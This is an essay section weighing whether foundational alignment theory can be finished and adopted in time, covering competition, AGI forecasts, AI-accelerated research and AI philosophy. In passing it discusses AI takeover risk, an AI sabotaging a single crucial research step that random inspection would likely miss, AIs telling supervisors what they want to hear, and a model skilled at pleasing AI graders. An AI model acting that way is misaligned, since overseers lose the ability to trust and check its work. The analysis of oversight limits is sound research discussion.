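The usual objection to national limits is that China will overtake a country that adopts them. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's view that how far democracies can slow down depends on the lead of American companies. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American progress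 slowed, they would have less to learn from, so a cautious US policy might not need a treaty with China. But the estimate would not justify an unlimited slowdown, since Chinese developers also make progress of their own.

### Would developers adopt a theory?

Foundational theory has the same problem at a later stage. A charity or university can work out a theory without any company's permission, and anyone can use it for free once it is published. But a developer still has to build a system that follows the theory. If that system is slower or less capable than competing systems, following the theory puts the developer at a disadvantage, just as a limit would.

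Developers might have to give up much more to use foundational theory than to add a guardrail. MIRI's private research programme looked for an alternative to gradient descent, and a company that adopted one would have had to abandon the training methods behind its existing models, whereas a guardrail can be added to those models. Theory that only helps engineers find a mistake takes little effort to use, so competition is less of an obstacle to the modest case for agent foundations than to the ambitious one. Developers would adopt a theory most readily if it made their systems more capable, but such a theory might also bring dangerous AI sooner, as Dai worried.

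In the illustrative comparison of programmes, constrained design removed 4.2% of the risk and theory removed 2.5%. If competition leaves a 50% chance that developers keep the limits, design falls to 2.1%, behind a theory that developers would certainly adopt. If there is also only a 50% chance that they would adopt the theory, theory falls to 1.25% and design is ahead again. With these figures, competition reverses the order only if developers are less than about 60% as likely to keep a limit as to adopt a theory. With Dewey's lower estimate of how well theory would fit, that threshold falls to about 24%.

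## Is there time for the theory, and can AI do it?

Developers can adopt a theory only if somebody finishes it before they need it. Yudkowsky thinks too little time remains for agent foundations to have much effect, and the field's slow progress makes that easy to believe. In 2014, MIRI described the problem of trusting a more intelligent successor, and a few people were still working on it in 2025. Many forecasts now put very powerful AI only a few years away.

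### Forecasts in late 2026

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, counts a system as AGI only if it has every mental ability that people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists. In January 2026 he thought such a system was five to ten years away, as Marcus recounts in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026). By October he expected it in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has admitted that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject more seriously.

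Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, forecasts something easier to build, a "minimal AGI" that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. In September he still gave it a 50% chance by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He expects what he calls full AGI, which could also develop new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI, as The Decoder explains in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. On his timetable, AI could do most ordinary mental work several years before it could do the most original theoretical work.

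Paul Christiano said in November's Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in Toronto, that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody could stop them. He thinks the chance would be about 50% if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real chance is much lower, and stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion.

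Recent experience is a reason to take these forecasts seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer on AI, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that expert forecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected slower progress. In August 2025, Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It had reached 94% by September 2026. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most of them correctly expected little effect on output or employment so far.

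Company leaders were the main exception, and Todd found them only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months. If Hassabis's estimate of two to three years is off by the same factor, AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2035. A theory that needs fifteen more years would come too late. It would also come about three years after Toby Ord's median date for transformative AI, 2038, but under his much broader forecast the theory still has a fair chance of being ready in time.

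### When slow theory would still pay

David Manheim called it premature to conclude that time has run out. His 2023 defence of agent foundations depended on other safety work holding off disaster while theorists prepare for superintelligence. He also pointed out that people who demand a full technical solution within a few years are assuming that governments will fail to slow AI down. He thought a short deadline would make every approach, not just theory, less likely to succeed.

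That last point is true but does little to help the case for theory. Suppose a short deadline cuts design's chance of maturing in time from 70% to 50%, and theory's from 20% to 2%. Design would go from being 3.5 times as likely as theory to be ready to being 25 times as likely.

Manheim claimed that theory already helps machine learning researchers. When asked for examples, he named research on goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. He traced this research to earlier work on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim for it. A reader objected that the early work had been conceptual, not mathematical. Manheim replied that agent foundations had always included conceptual work. His examples are good evidence that it helps to think carefully about agents, but weaker evidence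 that it helps to prove theorems about them.

The case for slow theory is clearest if AI development halts for a long time. Ord told Wiblin (2026) that he prefers a moratorium to a pause, because a pause implies that development will restart automatically, whereas a moratorium ends only if society finds a compelling reason to restart. A moratorium would suit theorists, who can rarely say when they will finish. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai suggests that a halt may have to be very long, because defending people against manipulation by AI may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take at least several decades.

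Some people who accept this would still leave theory until a halt begins, because the years before it may determine whether humanity survives. Their advice is sensible if the halt would last as long as necessary. But if it would last ten years and the theory takes fourteen, people have to start at least four years before the halt to finish in time.

People also disagree about when to pause. One participant in an online discussion thought a pause might be ten times as useful once AI could help with the research. Dai asked why there should be only one pause. An early pause could set a precedent and give people time to build AIs that are better at philosophy, which would make a later pause more productive.

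Christiano works on theory despite his short forecast. He leads the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical backup plan in case current alignment methods fail. He puts its chance of success closer to 10% than 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. He doubts he will be doing any relevant research in five to ten years unless politics slows AI down. A chance that low can justify a small group's work on the backup plan when the stakes are this high, but it would be a poor reason for most of the field to join them.

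### Shulman's month of research

Fast AIs might be able to do the research before the deadline. In the 2013 discussion *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, Carl Shulman expected 100 to 500 of them to do in under a month what might take 10 to 50 people almost 50 years.

The arithmetic is right. At 1,200 times human speed, 50 years of thinking takes 50/1,200 of a year, or about 15 days. Each AI could take the place of one person, so the argument doesn't depend on dividing the work among a larger group. In a month, 100 AIs would each do 100 years of work, for a total of 10,000 years, compared with 500 for ten people working for 50 years.

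However, nearly all of the work has to speed up. Let *h* be the share of the 50 years that still proceeds at human speed, because people have to check a result, for example, or an experiment takes a fixed time. If the AIs do the rest at 1,200 times human speed, the project takes

*50 × (h + (1 − h) / 1,200) years*

| Share of the work that stays at human speed | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 15 days |
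| 0.1% | 33 days |
| 1% | 6.5 months |
| 10% | 5 years |

For the work to finish within a month, the human-speed part can take only about 15 days, which is very little time to check half a century of research. But even the time in the last row is much shorter than 50 years, so Shulman's general point still holds if the work takes several years rather than a month.

Shulman wanted to give the AIs small questions whose answers people could grade. For instance, a researcher might ask for a computer-checkable proof of a minor result. Or the researcher might list ten papers, have the AI predict how useful the researcher would find each one, and then read one at random to test the prediction. Thousands of such answers could build on one another, with AIs checking other AIs and people inspecting a random sample.

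Random inspection works well against common errors. If 1% of 10,000 steps are wrong and people check 200 steps at random, they have about an 87% chance of finding at least one mistake. But if a single crucial step is wrong, perhaps because an AI sabotaged it, they have only a 2% chance of checking that step.

Shulman also relied on other controls. Designers can test copies of an AI, read its internal states and change what it wants, none of which they can do with a human employee. They could also make an AI easier to manage by giving it short-term goals and rewards that only its makers can provide. Shulman thought a leading developer might be more than a month ahead of its rivals, which would leave time for the project. Dai replied that if countries cooperated well enough to allow this, they could choose something safer, such as taking as long as they needed to build a friendly AI.

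### Which research speeds up most

Dai also expected such AIs to be much better at making AI more capable than at making it friendly, because they would be stronger at technical problems than at philosophical ones. That difference matters even if the AIs speed up both kinds of work.

Suppose that at today's pace dangerous AI is 10 years away and the theory is 20 years away. If AI doubles the speed of all research, they will be 5 and 10 years away, and the theory will still come too late. It would arrive first only if AI sped up theory more than twice as much as capabilities. Using AI to do research therefore helps with the deadline only if it speeds up safety research more than capabilities research, or if people hold back capabilities while the AIs work.

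So far the acceleration in capabilities is easier to measure. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. If capabilities advance at twice their old speed, the theory in the example would have to advance more than four times as fast as before.

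Christiano fears a much larger jump. In his second lecture he argued that mathematics had advanced more in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning did the same. His answer, reported in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), was that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but that companies are also putting far more money and attention into automating it.

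AI also helps with alignment. Anthropic's automated researchers, for example, have reduced alignment failures in its models. Such experimental work on trained systems may be enough without deep theory. One safety researcher guessed that a huge amount of it, done very well with help from powerful AIs, could cut the risk of a takeover from 50% to 5%. A critic thought this far too optimistic because many of the methods would succeed or fail together. The critic also worried that AIs would tell their supervisors what they wanted to hear.

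### What AI has done in mathematics

Few people foresaw how quickly AI would learn to do original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. These are seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He also reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026.

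In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. In its original form it is a statement about where a certain function equals zero, but it is best known for what it implies about prime numbers. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are below any number *x*. If the hypothesis is true, then for all but small values of *x* the error in this estimate is less than

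*√x × ln x / 8π*

There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula overestimates the count by 38,263. The hypothesis implies that the error here is less than about 1.1 million. It also limits the error for numbers so large that no computer could ever count up to them.

The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The first version had 17.4 million lines, and Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. People can know that the theorem is true without reading either version, as long as they check that the few lines stating the theorem mean what mathematicians mean by it.

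This helps agent foundations wherever researchers have already stated a precise question. One question in the notes on tiling is how small an agent's errors must be for a result about trusting its later self to still hold. Questions like this once took specialists months. If AI can answer them in hours, some of the steps that theorists must take one after another will become much shorter. But many of the problems MIRI described in 2014 do not yet have a precise statement to prove.

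### Proofs, definitions and judgements

Proving theorems is only one part of theoretical research. Someone has to find the right definitions before there is anything to prove, and some questions stay philosophical even after people agree on the definitions.

| Kind of work | Example | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Showing that an algorithm is a logical inductor | Run a proof checker, after confirming that the formal statement is the intended one |
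| Finding the right definition | Deciding what makes beliefs about unproved mathematics good | Work out its consequences, try it on cases and see whether other researchers can build on it |
| Judging a philosophical answer | Deciding whether it is rational to take one box | Examine the arguments, without any agreed test of the conclusion |

Ord used Claude Shannon's information theory to explain to Wiblin why mathematics is more than proof. Today anyone can ask how much information a noisy telephone line can carry, but before Shannon people didn't know how to ask the question. His central definition says that an event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time then produces an average of

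*−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits*

per toss. Shannon proved that nobody can reliably compress a long record of such tosses to fewer than about 0.47 bits each, and that people can get as close to this as they like. The theorem is the reason to think he had chosen a good definition, since it connects the formula to something engineers already wanted to do.

A proof checker cannot make that connection. Suppose a researcher asks an AI to define a "safe successor" so that an agent can always prove its successor is safe. The AI could define it as one that never does anything. Every theorem about it would pass Lean, but the definition would be useless. Anyone would notice this fault, but people might take years to find one that appears only in unusual situations, as they did with Solomonoff induction.

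Hassabis said in January that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving one. AI has shown some originality within existing mathematics. It disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, and Ord was impressed because the disproof linked two areas that nobody had known were related. He saw less evidence that AI could decide which questions are interesting or create a new theory.

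Ord had the same doubt about research on AI itself. In Wiblin's summary, current models might manage a long series of small improvements, but had not yet shown they could produce rare creative ideas such as connectionism, the approach of building intelligence from networks of simple units. Ord also expected a model to make at least one blatant error in an hour's conversation, plus others only a specialist would notice.

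He said this in July 2026, before the autumn's surge of mathematical results, and models may have improved since. A good test would be to train a system only on writing from before 2016 and ask it for a criterion for good beliefs about unproved mathematics. If it produced something as useful as logical induction, that would be much better evidence that AI can do this kind of theory than another difficult proof would be.

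### Whether AI can do philosophy

In 2012, Yudkowsky held that philosophical questions are hard because nobody knows which procedure would answer them. The recent proofs do not refute this view, because he did not mean problems like the Riemann hypothesis, which was a clear question that needed an extremely long argument.

Dai asked Yudkowsky whether one procedure might solve all philosophical problems. Yudkowsky thought this very unlikely, but noted that one procedure, science, had turned out to solve all empirical problems. He was more hopeful that the answers would be simpler than the problems look. If so, an AI might find an answer that people could recognise as right once they saw it. People recognise many mathematical ideas this way, but few philosophical answers have convinced everyone who understood them.

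As a shortcut, Shulman proposed having AIs predict what people would conclude. Dai answered that a system that could do this without already having the correct account of philosophy would probably be superintelligent in many other fields and therefore dangerous. Language models have weakened this objection, because they learned philosophical arguments from human writing along with everything else and can often predict what a philosopher would say about a new case. But an AI that predicts people's present opinions will also reproduce their mistakes. Shulman's plan would eventually need predictions of what people would think after a hundred years of reflection. The only way to check a prediction about a philosopher's views is to ask the philosopher, so nobody could check those.

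The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic, arguing in *Can AI do philosophy?* that AI could well do good philosophy. He accepts, though, that its answers will generally be impossible to verify. Dai discussed the same problem in a 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. One question was whether AIs' philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.

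There are signs of such a lag, at least in some models. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz rates OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra very high on intelligence and very low on wisdom. He found it extremely good at hard problems, bad at working out what the user wanted, and skilled at producing whatever another AI would grade highly. This is one reviewer's opinion, but he reports that most other feedback was negative too. Skill at pleasing AI graders is a particular problem for Shulman's plan, in which AIs check one another's work. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI will prioritize making its next models nicer to work with, but they could become much nicer without getting any better at philosophy.

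Ord worries that models give answers the user will find convincing instead of pointing out the weakest part of their own argument. This does little harm in mathematics, because a proof checker tests only whether the proof is valid. But in philosophy, almost the only test is whether an argument convinces careful readers. An AI that has learned to convince people could pass that test with a wrong answer, and readers would have no independent way to tell.

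Forethought has also discussed whether people could recognise an AI that was superhuman at philosophy. A weak chess player can tell that a program is stronger because it keeps winning, but philosophy has no equivalent of a win. Researchers could test some of the necessary skills. They might plant a subtle error in each of a hundred arguments and count how many the AI finds, or see whether it gives the same verdict when they reword a question. Good results would justify using the AI as a critic, but wouldn't show that its own conclusions were true, since a person can be very good at finding faults in others' arguments and still hold mistaken views.

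People would therefore still need some understanding of their own. Ord points out that a researcher who hands an AI a four-hour task also loses what those four hours would have taught. That may not matter for a routine proof, but it matters a good deal if the research is meant to make people less confused about agency, as MIRI's staff usually said. Theorists who have already worked on these problems would be better at choosing questions for the AIs and noticing bad definitions, which is a reason to keep some of them working even if AI eventually does most of the research. Their learning is also part of the work that stays at human speed. If it takes five years, Shulman's project takes at least five years, however fast the AIs work.
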